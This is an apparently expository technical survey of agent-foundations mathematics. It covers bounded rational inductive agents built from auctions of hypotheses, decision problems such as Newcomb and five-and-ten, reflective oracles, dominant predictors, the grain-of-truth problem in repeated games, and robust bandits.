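This is unusual, because the standard theory of repeated choice, the study of multi-armed bandits, assumes that every option has a reward in every round, whether or not anyone takes it. It judges an agent by its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by following the best of a given set of experts. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, while the other pays 1 if the agent takes the safe option and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever a deterministic agent does, the option it didn't take looks better by 1/2, so its regret never shrinks. Bandit algorithms avoid this by randomizing their choices in a way the environment can't predict.

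Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on such a coin, and they show that minimising regret can be harmful even when the agent has one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first earns 3/4, and one that always takes the second earns 1/4. The expected regret is p²/4, so an agent minimises it by always taking the second option, which earns the least.

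### Why the agent needs estimates

A simpler theory, in which the agent tries out policies and repeats those that earned the most, fails because the tests may be biased. Suppose the agent chooses one of two numbers each day and receives it as its reward. The numbers are 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on even days. Policy A takes the larger number. Policy B takes the smallest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent tests A on odd days and B on even days, A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Choosing at random which policy to test each day would remove the bias, but it requires the coin again.

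Oesterheld and colleagues instead have each hypothesis recommend an option in every round and promise a reward hₜ for it. The agent also announces an estimate eₜ of the reward from its own choice. Policy A can now promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. We compare its results with its promises, so it no longer matters which days the agent tests it on.

### The two conditions

The first condition is that the agent doesn't overestimate on average. In the limit as T grows,

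(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the first T rounds.

The second condition is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round t if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, so that hₜ > eₜ. A test set M for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis before round T is

Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds t in M with t < T.

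The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the record on some test set tends to −∞ as T runs through the rounds of rejection. A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses is an agent that doesn't overestimate and that covers every hypothesis in the class. The class usually consists of all efficiently computable hypotheses.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. To meet both, an agent has to look for good options. If its estimates are low, it has to test the hypotheses that promise more, and if they are high, it has to earn rewards that match them.

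In the problem with the safe option, the hypothesis "take the safe option, promise 1/2" has a record of exactly 0 on every test set. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate is eventually always at least 1/2, and its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the limit. The other option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the safe option tends to 1.

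Hypotheses can specialise, as traders can in logical induction. A hypothesis that works only on a rare kind of problem can promise 0 on all other problems without losing anything.

### Choosing by auction

To build a BRIA, we list the hypotheses and give each one an account, which starts at 0. Every round then has three steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
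2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and announces the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, whether it won or not.

The allowance for hypothesis i in round n can be 1/(n · i²) if i < n, and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total allowance per round shrinks to 0.

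We can verify the first condition by adding up the hypotheses' money. Their total wealth equals the allowances paid so far, plus the rewards, minus the winning bids. This total never falls below 0, because no hypothesis can bid more than it has. Since the winning bids are the estimates, the estimates exceed the rewards by at most the sum of the allowances. Over the first million rounds this sum is less than 24, or 0.000024 per round.

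For the second condition, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often. If the hypothesis won only finitely many auctions, its allowance would eventually raise its wealth above 1, and it could then bid its full promise and win whenever it promised more than the agent's estimate. So it must win infinitely often. Whenever the agent rejects it, its wealth is below its promise and therefore below 1. Since its allowance grows without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, so its record tends to −∞.

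*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces the earlier history of such auctions in machine learning, from programs whose rules bid to post messages on a shared board to Baum's "Hayek Machine", which strictly enforced property rights among the bidders. It describes both the BRIA conditions and the logical induction criterion as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can consistently beat the market.

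### Five and ten

We can run the auction on the five-and-ten problem, multiplying all amounts by ten so that the rewards are 5 and 10. There are three hypotheses:

- Low recommends 5 and promises 5.
- High recommends 10 and promises 9.
- Boaster recommends 5 and promises 10.

They start with 5, 4.5 and 12 units of money, and for these few rounds each receives a constant allowance of 1.

| Round | Bids (Low, High, Boaster) | Winner | Pays | Receives | Wealth afterwards (Low, High, Boaster) |
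|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4.5, 10 | Boaster | 10 | 5 | 6, 5.5, 8 |
| 2 | 5, 5.5, 8 | Boaster | 8 | 5 | 7, 6.5, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6.5, 6 | High | 6.5 | 10 | 8, 11, 7 |
| 4 | 5, 9, 7 | High | 9 | 10 | 9, 13, 8 |
| 5 | 5, 9, 8 | High | 9 | 10 | 10, 15, 9 |

Boaster loses money each time it wins, while High gains at least 1. If Boaster had started with 1,000 units, it would have controlled the agent for a few hundred rounds before losing its lead. Garrabrant's rich trader never lost anything, because it bet against an action that the agent then didn't take. No hypothesis can make such a bet here. A hypothesis that estimates a low reward for 10 can only bid low on it, which doesn't stop High from bidding 9. To keep the agent away from 10, a hypothesis has to promise more than 9 for taking 5, and the agent immediately checks that promise.

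High's promise of 9 guarantees only that the agent's average reward is at least 9 in the limit, which the agent can achieve by taking 10 just 80% of the time. A hypothesis that promises exactly 10 raises this share to 100%. It pays 10 and receives 10, so it makes no profit but stays solvent. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld described this as competition removing the profit margin.

### Running time and speed of learning

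The auction only has to calculate bids and find the largest, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search for prices at which a set of orders balances. If each hypothesis needs at most about t² steps in round t, the agent needs about t² · q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as log log t. The factor q(t) is needed because the number of hypotheses with money in their accounts has to keep growing.

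It can't disappear altogether, for the same reason that no computable predictor is universal. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, even though the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate whenever that estimate is below 1.

The agent can learn slowly even if each round is fast. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list is the only one that recommends the better option, and the others keep bidding 0.5. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 5 × 10²² rounds to accumulate enough for its first winning bid. If we replace 1/n by 1/√n in the allowance, it needs only about 800. But the agent may then overestimate its rewards by a total of about 3,300 in the first million rounds, compared with 24 before, because hypotheses that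 overestimate the reward also get more to spend. Oesterheld described this trade-off to Filan, saying that the agent should find the good hypothesis early without wasting many rounds on bad ones. The conditions don't specify which allowance schedule to use.

### What the agent is sure to earn

Suppose a fast program can identify an option aₜ in each round and compute a number Lₜ such that aₜ yields a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. In the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of the Lₜ. The proof uses the same argument as for the safe option, because whenever the agent follows the hypothesis that recommends aₜ and promises Lₜ, it receives at least Lₜ.

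The option has to actually yield the reward, but nobody has to prove that it will. This helps in repeated versions of Troll Bridge, where an agent that relies on PA's proofs refuses to cross. If PA is consistent, crossing succeeds every time the agent tries it, so a BRIA learns to cross. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is always right. The theorem does not apply to Garrabrant's version, where the predictor is as powerful as the agent. There, as with exploration, tests of 5 that the predictor doesn't foresee yield almost nothing once the agent usually takes 10, so the hypothesis that recommends 5 can't deliver a promised reward of 0.1.

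A second theorem covers bets on facts that are too hard to calculate. Suppose that in each round an option pays 1 if a new, very distant digit of pi is a 7. The sequence of rewards counts as random with mean μ if the average reward tends to μ on every infinite set of rounds that a program can pick out in advance within a given time. (The proof requires dividing by the number of rounds, but the printed definition omits this.) If the digits are random in this sense with mean 0.1, the agent earns at least 0.1 per round in the limit. If the alternative to the bet is a guaranteed 0.05, the agent eventually learns to bet most of the time.

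The time limit must be long enough to cover the agent's own calculations, because the agent chooses when to test. If it could foresee the digits, it might test the bet only when the digit was not a 7, which would ruin the record of an accurate hypothesis. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than μ, say 0.09 when μ is 0.1. Its record rises by about 0.01 per test, while the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 0.1 would drift up and down by chance.

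These guarantees are about averages. A logical inductor's price for a sentence converges, but a BRIA asked for the fair price of a coin toss will, as Oesterheld told Filan, keep giving every possible answer infinitely often, with wrong answers becoming ever rarer. Its estimates also need not be consistent with each other in the way probabilities are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could ensure this. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA using a logical inductor whose agent randomises its actions.

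### Two such agents in a game

In a game, each player's reward depends on the other's choice, and the other player may be another BRIA. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. (Dividing by 3 brings the rewards into the required range.) Defecting gives a reward of at least 1 whatever the opponent does, so a BRIA averages at least 1 in the limit.

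Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a near-converse. If a distribution over pairs of moves gives both players more than they could secure with a single fixed move, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a distribution as close to it as we like. In the prisoner's dilemma, two BRIAs can therefore cooperate almost all the time, whereas regret minimisers always end up defecting.

In the proof, both agents estimate 1.5 in every round and cooperate in 90% of rounds. The other rounds are reserved for tests, in which one player tries a move and its opponent gives the response that is worst for that player. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 2.9, the agent tests it only in rounds where the opponent also defects. Each test yields 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 1.9 each time, and the agent can reject it forever.

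This shows that the conditions allow cooperation, but not that agents will learn it without someone coordinating their tests. The conditions also allow bad outcomes. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Any fixed move can lose every time, so the guaranteed average is 0, and the theorem allows a pair of BRIAs in which one player wins about nine rounds out of ten. The loser could have won half of the rounds by tossing its coin, but the theory doesn't require it to randomise.

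With the auction itself, a BRIA that plays against an exact copy learns to cooperate, because whenever a defecting hypothesis wins one auction, the same hypothesis wins the other. But if the hypotheses can base their recommendations on something that differs between the players, such as a pixel in a camera image, they can defect at different times, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents mostly learned to defect, though he noted that the hypotheses were too simple to try to coordinate. He told Filan that different versions of the paper contain different results, one of which leads to Nash equilibrium (where neither player gains by changing only its own move), and that he was unsure what the right conclusion was.

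### What testing still costs

A logical inductor can test a new trader with almost no risk by giving it a little money and tracking its bets. Advice about actions, however, has to be followed to be tested. As Oesterheld remarked to Filan, someone who ignores the advice to exercise more never learns whether it was right. A BRIA therefore has to keep following hypotheses that have done terribly, in case they were just unlucky.

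These tests become rare, but a bad hypothesis can determine when they happen. Suppose the best option gives a reward of 0.9, no honest hypothesis bids more than that, and Boaster is first on the list. Boaster recommends an option that gives a reward of 0.5, but promises 1 on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of 2, and 0 on all other days. It loses only 0.5 each time it wins with a bid of 1, and the allowance of 1/n adds up to about 0.69 between one of these days and the next. Once Boaster has saved one unit, it can therefore win on every power of 2 forever. The agent's long-run average doesn't suffer, but, as with exploration at a rate of 1/n, it gets nearly all the decisions on those days wrong. Changing the allowance to another easily computed schedule doesn't help, because the total is still infinite and Boaster can win the same way by spacing its bids differently.

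Testing an option even once may be disastrous if the decision can't be undone. If one option destroys everything of value, some hypothesis still recommends it and promises a reward of 1, so an agent whose estimates stay below 1 must eventually try it. After that, every option gives a reward of 0, and the agent can satisfy both conditions perfectly by estimating 0.

### Plans and policies

The conditions concern only the reward of the current round. If a blue box gives a high reward this round but lowers the rewards of the next 1,000, a BRIA still takes it. When a task consists of separate episodes, we can treat a plan for a whole episode as one option. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested paying the winner of each auction its share of all later rewards, discounted by their delay. He hadn't analysed this in detail, and he noted that a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan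 can't bid what the plan is worth, because its bid has to account for a worse hypothesis taking over halfway.

Selling the rights to future rewards creates its own problems. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss tomorrow and a reward the day after, 15 for heads and 5 for tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the rights. If the rules force owners to sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a rival can wait for the toss and buy the rights for slightly over 10 only if it lands heads. The first bidder then gets about 7.5 on average and will no longer bid 10, so the agent may prefer an action worth 8. If owners may refuse to sell, a rich bidder can cheaply buy the rights to rewards over a long period and keep everyone else out.

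*Economy of Minds* (2026) proves a bound for auctions over tasks with several steps. If the winner at each step is within ε of the best available agent, the total loss is at most ε · (1 + γ + γ² + ...), where γ is the discount factor, which is 10ε for γ = 0.9. To show that winners are this good, the proof assumes that all bids are close to the true values. A BRIA has to reach accurate bids by testing, so the bound doesn't solve Oesterheld's problem of what to bid when others may interrupt the plan.

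Updateless choice is also difficult for the auction. In Garrabrant's second obstacle, with utilities in thousandths, the best policy takes 5 when a random bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, earning 5 in the first case and 110 in the second. But when the bit is 0, taking 10 earns 10, and some hypothesis will bid that much. A hypothesis that follows the best policy has to bid about 11 to win and earns only 5, so it loses about 6. It could recover this loss by bidding 104 when the bit is 1, but a rival that bids only in those rounds can offer 109 and win them instead. Competition therefore pushes the agent towards taking 10 in both cases.

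We can avoid this by holding the auction before anyone sees the bit and letting hypotheses bid for whole policies. The best policy then earns 57.5 on average and should win. But for a logical fact such as a digit of pi, the auction would have to happen before any bidder had calculated the digit, and the theory doesn't determine how early that should be.

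## Reflective oracles: predictors that can model themselves

A predictor that competes with every program of a certain kind usually can't be a program of that kind. Putnam showed this for computable predictors, and the auction in the previous section had to be slower than its hypotheses for the same reason. This is a serious problem for a predictor whose world contains other predictors like it. Reflective oracles remove the problem in the setting where programs predict sequences, rather than the one where sentences are assigned probabilities. Every program gets access to an imaginary device, the oracle, which answers questions about programs that have access to the same device. A mixture of such programs can then be a program of the same kind.

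### Questions that depend on their own answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a game of matching pennies between two programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. Giving them an oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it covers only programs that don't use an oracle, and the players now use one.

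A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may query the oracle itself. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is 0.
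- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any chance of a 1.

To see why the third rule is necessary, let L be a program that queries the oracle on whether L will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle can't always answer 1, because L would then always output 0, and it can't always answer 0, because L would then always output 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and only x = 1/2 satisfies the rules. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that L outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

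A program can estimate another program's output probability to any accuracy by querying the oracle with different thresholds. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow the range to a width of 1/1024. But no program can use the answers to determine that a probability is exactly 1/2, which L would need to know to create a paradox.

The oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by using a generalization of Brouwer's theorem, the theorem behind the market maker's prices in logical induction. They start from any tentative list of answer probabilities and output probabilities, and correct each entry using the others. Where an output probability equals the threshold, any answer probability counts as a correction, so a list may have many corrected versions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky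 Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, allows for this and guarantees that some list is one of its own corrected versions, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then answers as if the program output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.8, dividing the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs.

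### A predictor inside its own class

We can now treat each program as a hypothesis about a sequence of bits. Given the bits so far, the oracle assigns a probability that the program outputs 1 next, and the remaining probability goes to 0. The oracle does this even if the program never halts, so each hypothesis is a proper probability measure, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to the probability of the string. For a fixed oracle, Kusum calls the set of these hypotheses the reflective class. It includes all computable measures.

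This class has a member that dominates all the others. The construction comes from Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Let S(x) be the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in the class. As with M, we can approximate S from below, but its forecasts are ratios of two such sums. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program R that uses its own code. After the string x, R outputs the bit b with probability

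S(xb) / R(x),

where R(x) is the probability that R itself produces x. R gets this number from the oracle to any accuracy it needs, so only the numerator has to be approximated from below. The oracle may add missing probability to R's outputs but never removes any. Hence

R(xb) ≥ R(x) · S(xb)/R(x) = S(xb) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(xb),

and R dominates every ν in the class.

An oracle with fixed answers can't achieve this. Kusum points out that the best predictor for hypotheses that use such an oracle has forecasts that are only limit computable relative to that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute those forecasts, but it also makes new hypotheses possible, and the best predictor for these has forecasts that are only limit computable relative to the stronger oracle.

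Putnam's construction fails against R. Let N be a program that uses the oracle at each step to check whether R's forecast for a 1 exceeds 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. N belongs to the class, so R's total log loss can exceed N's by only a limited amount. Whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, N is certain to output the bit to which R gives the lower probability, so R's loss at that step is at least one bit more than N's. At the other steps, R's loss is on average no lower than N's. So with probability 1, R's forecast is exactly 1/2 at all but finitely many steps. The oracle's answers may be random at those steps, which makes the sequence designed to defeat R a series of coin tosses.

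### Incomplete models

Each hypothesis in the reflective class gives a probability for every bit, whereas the pattern "every even bit copies the bit before it" leaves the odd bits open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a partial claim as the set of all probability measures that agree with it. This set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set. It doesn't specify how likely each measure is to be the true one.

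An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, but with probability 0.3 its report is uniformly random, regardless of the true state. Each report then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process the sensor measures.

Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models, under mild conditions on how they are updated, there is a forecaster that learns all the true ones. Each model is a set of possible data sources, and if the actual source belongs to one of these sets, the forecasts converge to that set with probability 1. The source can be far more complex than the forecaster and may react to its forecasts. The forecaster is a market based on logical induction. Each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true, and the market's forecasts are those at which the gamblers together make no profit.

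The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and the forecasts become reliable only over a future period that we have to choose in advance. A Bayesian who has learned a complete model, by contrast, can forecast arbitrarily far ahead. Kosoy also doesn't consider computing time.

### Correcting the predictor with its own forecasts

Kusum shows that R learns a large class of incomplete models without any gamblers. Each model consists of two computable functions, a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For the copying rule, both bounds equal the previous bit at even positions. At odd positions they are 0 and 1, which allows any probability.

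The proof compares R with a corrected version of itself:

1. Take R's forecast at each step. If it lies between the bounds, keep it. Otherwise, move it to the nearest bound.
2. We can compute the corrected forecasts from R's, and the oracle makes R's forecasts available to programs in the class. The corrected predictor is therefore also in the class.
3. R dominates the corrected predictor. On every sequence, R's total log loss (with natural logarithms) exceeds that of the corrected predictor by at most (K + C) ln 2. Here K is the length of the shortest program for the two bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them.
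4. If the true probability lies within the bounds, a correction of size d improves the expected log loss by at least 2d².

For example, let the bounds be 0.6 and 0.8, and let R's forecast be 0.5. The corrected forecast is 0.6, so d is 0.1 and 2d² is 0.02. The correction helps least when the true probability is also 0.6, and even then the expected improvement is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201.

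If the true probability is 0.7, the improvement is about 0.061.

Since the improvements can't exceed the limit in step 3, the corrections can't go on being large. Let dₜ be the distance between R's forecast and the permitted interval at step t. For every source that respects the bounds, the expected value of Σ dₜ² is at most

½ · (K + C) · ln 2.

If K + C is 100 bits, this is about 34.7, so the expected number of steps at which R's forecast violates the bounds by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. M has nearly the same limit when a 100-bit program prints the entire sequence. For R, the 100 bits only have to describe the bounds, and the rest of the source can be uncomputable.

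Step 2 fails for M. M's forecasts are only limit computable, so a predictor that corrects them need not be among the hypotheses that M dominates.

We get the results on selected bits by setting the two bounds equal wherever a rule makes a prediction. If a computable rule is always right when it predicts and makes infinitely many predictions, R's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1. M can fail to converge in this way unless we normalise it. R also learns random patterns. If every even bit is 1 with probability 1/3, regardless of the earlier bits, then R's probability that the next even bit is 1 converges to 1/3 with probability 1, even if no program could generate the odd bits. Whether normalised M learns such patterns is an open question, because Kusum's proof depends on the oracle.

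As with normalised M, a program must be able to determine whether the rule applies, so rules that depend on whether a sentence is provable still don't qualify.

Kusum extends the theorem to claims about the next m bits, such as "at least three of the next ten bits are 1". The bound then grows by a factor of m, and K must include the description of the claim and about log₂ m more bits.

### Calibration on every sequence

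A similar comparison shows that R is calibrated. Suppose R keeps giving a 1 a probability of 0.8, but only 70% of these bits are 1. A rival can copy R everywhere else and lower these forecasts slightly, to 0.784. On average, it then gains

0.7 · ln(0.784/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.216/0.2) ≈ 0.0089

per forecast. The rival is in the class, because we can compute its forecasts from R's. If describing it takes 100 bits, including the constant, R can't fall behind by more than 69.3 in total, and the rival would pass this limit after about 7,750 such forecasts. The error therefore can't persist.

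Kusum's theorem weights the forecasts much as the calibration theorem for logical inductors does, but each weight is a computable function of the forecast alone. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to 0 on every sequence. A logical inductor has a comparable guarantee only with feedback, but R always has this because it receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

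We can choose the dominant predictor so that its forecasts encode the whole class. Kusum reserves the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on for this purpose. After each one, the new predictor forecasts 1/3 + p/3, where p is a single forecast of a single hypothesis. A sequence can begin with only one of these histories, so the change affects at most one forecast on any sequence, and the new predictor still gives every string at least a third of the probability it had under R. Anyone with these forecasts can reconstruct every hypothesis in the class without using the oracle again.

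### Arithmetic with a reflective oracle

R gives the completions of PA positive total probability, whereas M gives them zero. Consider a program that reads the truth values of the first n − 1 sentences, adds them to PA, and searches for a proof or a refutation of sentence n. It outputs 1 for a proof and 0 for a refutation. If neither exists, the program never stops, so the oracle supplies a probability for each output, and either truth value is consistent with the previous ones. Repeated for each sentence, the completed program draws a random completion of PA. R dominates this program because it belongs to the reflective class, so R also gives the completions positive probability.

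This removes one of the main obstacles to feeding truth values to a sequence predictor. If we update R on each theorem as a proof search finds it, the probability of the accumulated evidence never falls below some positive number, and the updated probabilities of all other sentences converge.

But R's probabilities for the sentences that PA leaves open depend on how the oracle fills in missing outputs, which may have nothing to do with arithmetical truth. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, and a sentence that begins with "for every number" is not generally such a question. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. We can ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If there is a counterexample, the oracle must answer 1, so an answer of 0 would prove the conjecture. If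 there is no counterexample, the program never stops and the oracle may give either answer, so an answer of 1 doesn't tell us whether the conjecture is true.

The oracle also answers questions about a program immediately and correctly, even if the program would take a very long time to run, such as one that calculates a distant digit of pi. Reflective oracles let a predictor model itself, but they still assume logical omniscience.

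No reflective oracle is computable, because we could use a computable one to compute the probabilities of the random completion above, and no coherent assignment over PA is computable. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this to programs with more than two possible outputs. Other reflective oracles are much further from being computable. When a program never stops, the way an oracle assigns the missing probability can encode anything, so for every probability measure there is a reflective oracle that makes that measure computable.

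### Agents that choose with the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. A program W takes the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its input and returns what happens. The agent can't simply run W to compare the actions, because W may contain other agents that are doing the same. Instead, let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

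where u is the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The overall probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent takes action 0.

This agent has no five-and-ten problem, because W already specifies the results of actions it doesn't take. The oracle solves the problem of predicting other agents, but someone still has to provide W.

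If several such agents play a game, their strategies always form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each agent tosses a fair coin, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers at the threshold. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. In the game of chicken, one oracle makes the first driver swerve and another makes the second driver swerve, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play, which the agents would otherwise have to settle between themselves.

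### The grain-of-truth problem

These agents know each other's programs. Explaining how agents could learn to predict each other is harder. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in a repeated game, provided that each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability, a condition they called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. For example, if each player assumes that the other's strategy is computable and gives every computable strategy some probability, the best response may be uncomputable. Each player may then be using a strategy that the other has ruled out.

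Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed date or until someone defects, then defects forever. For any belief a player has about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some strategy in the class is a best response. Later theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggested that richer classes with this property were impossible.

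In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a class, consisting of all strategies that programs can compute with a shared reflective oracle. According to Wyeth and colleagues, their paper concentrated on games with unknown rules and didn't correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues supply one for repeated games with computable payoffs in which all players see each other's moves. Each player models the others with a strategy that is constructed in the same way as R and dominates the whole class, and plays a best response to that model. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

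A Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless two actions have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young argued from this that if the payoffs change by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability 0, so the players won't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't cover payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two expected values exactly equal. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires every random strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random one is reasonably likely to take.

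The solution depends heavily on all players using the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify but suggest it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of one mind. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider the problem open despite the work on reflective oracles, because they want a class that is natural as well as general. The disagreement seems to be more about whether a shared oracle is an acceptable assumption than about the theorems.

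### Unknown games and self-prediction

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had already used reflective oracles in 2015 to define a variant of AIXI. This variant mixes all environments that programs with the oracle can produce, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents like itself. It also uses the oracle to choose between actions, as the agent above does, because approximating two expected values can never establish that they are equal.

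A reflective AIXI may still have a prior that discourages it from trying anything new. For games whose rules the players don't know, Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each agent draws an environment from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the real one. It draws again once the remaining rewards carry only a small fraction of the weight that all future rewards had at the last draw. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before and the fraction is one tenth, the agent draws again after 22 steps. The fraction shrinks to 0 over time.

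The theorem assumes that the prior weights add up to 1 and that we can compute them to any accuracy. Under these assumptions, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 in any computable game. The agents don't have to know the rules, or even that there are other players. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable too. But an agent caught in a trap can still satisfy the guarantee, as with Lattimore's BayesExp.

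An agent can also be uncertain about its own future behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions the way it predicts everything else, instead of planning them, and chooses the current action that is best given those predictions. This makes sense only if its own policy is among the policies it considers possible, and the original proposal had no example where this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class provides one. They leave open whether the agent's behaviour then approaches AIXI's, which Catt and colleagues had shown only under a further technical condition.

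*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which determines both the agent's actions and its perceptions. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter programs. Two similar agents take less code to describe together than two unrelated ones, so an agent with this prior treats its own choices as evidence about the choices of others, and it acts on that evidence in accordance with evidential decision theory.

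In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, let q be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent. The expected reward is 2q for cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) for defecting, so the agent cooperates if q is above 3/4. Two copies of the causal agent described above would defect.

These agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition while considering all computable universes when their universal prior uses reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents who satisfy this condition converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", up to some small ε. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to those of others. But an agent that always takes 5 because it expects nothing from 10 also meets this best-response condition. The oracle gives agents consistent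 beliefs about one another, but it doesn't correct their beliefs about actions they never take.

### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with an incomplete model usually can't calculate a single expected utility, because the measures in the set give different values. It can instead choose the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. If one action's expected utility ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and another's is 0.5, the agent takes the second because its minimum is higher.

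Kosoy and Pathak study how quickly an agent can learn to do this, and how much computation it needs. In their robust bandit problem, an unknown hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to each option. In every round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution from the corresponding set, and the learner sees an outcome and receives a reward that depends on the option and the outcome. The learner's regret after T rounds is

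T · V − (its expected total reward),

where V is the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis. In the example above, V is 0.5. An adversary could have given 0.9 for the first option every time, but the learner isn't charged for missing this.

Their main result covers the case where options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, possibly of many dimensions. The reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the option to the average outcome. A further condition keeps the solutions of these equations from merely touching the edge of the ball of outcomes. A learner can then keep its regret to about √T, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants, using computation polynomial in T and the size of the problem. No learner can improve on √T by more than such factors.

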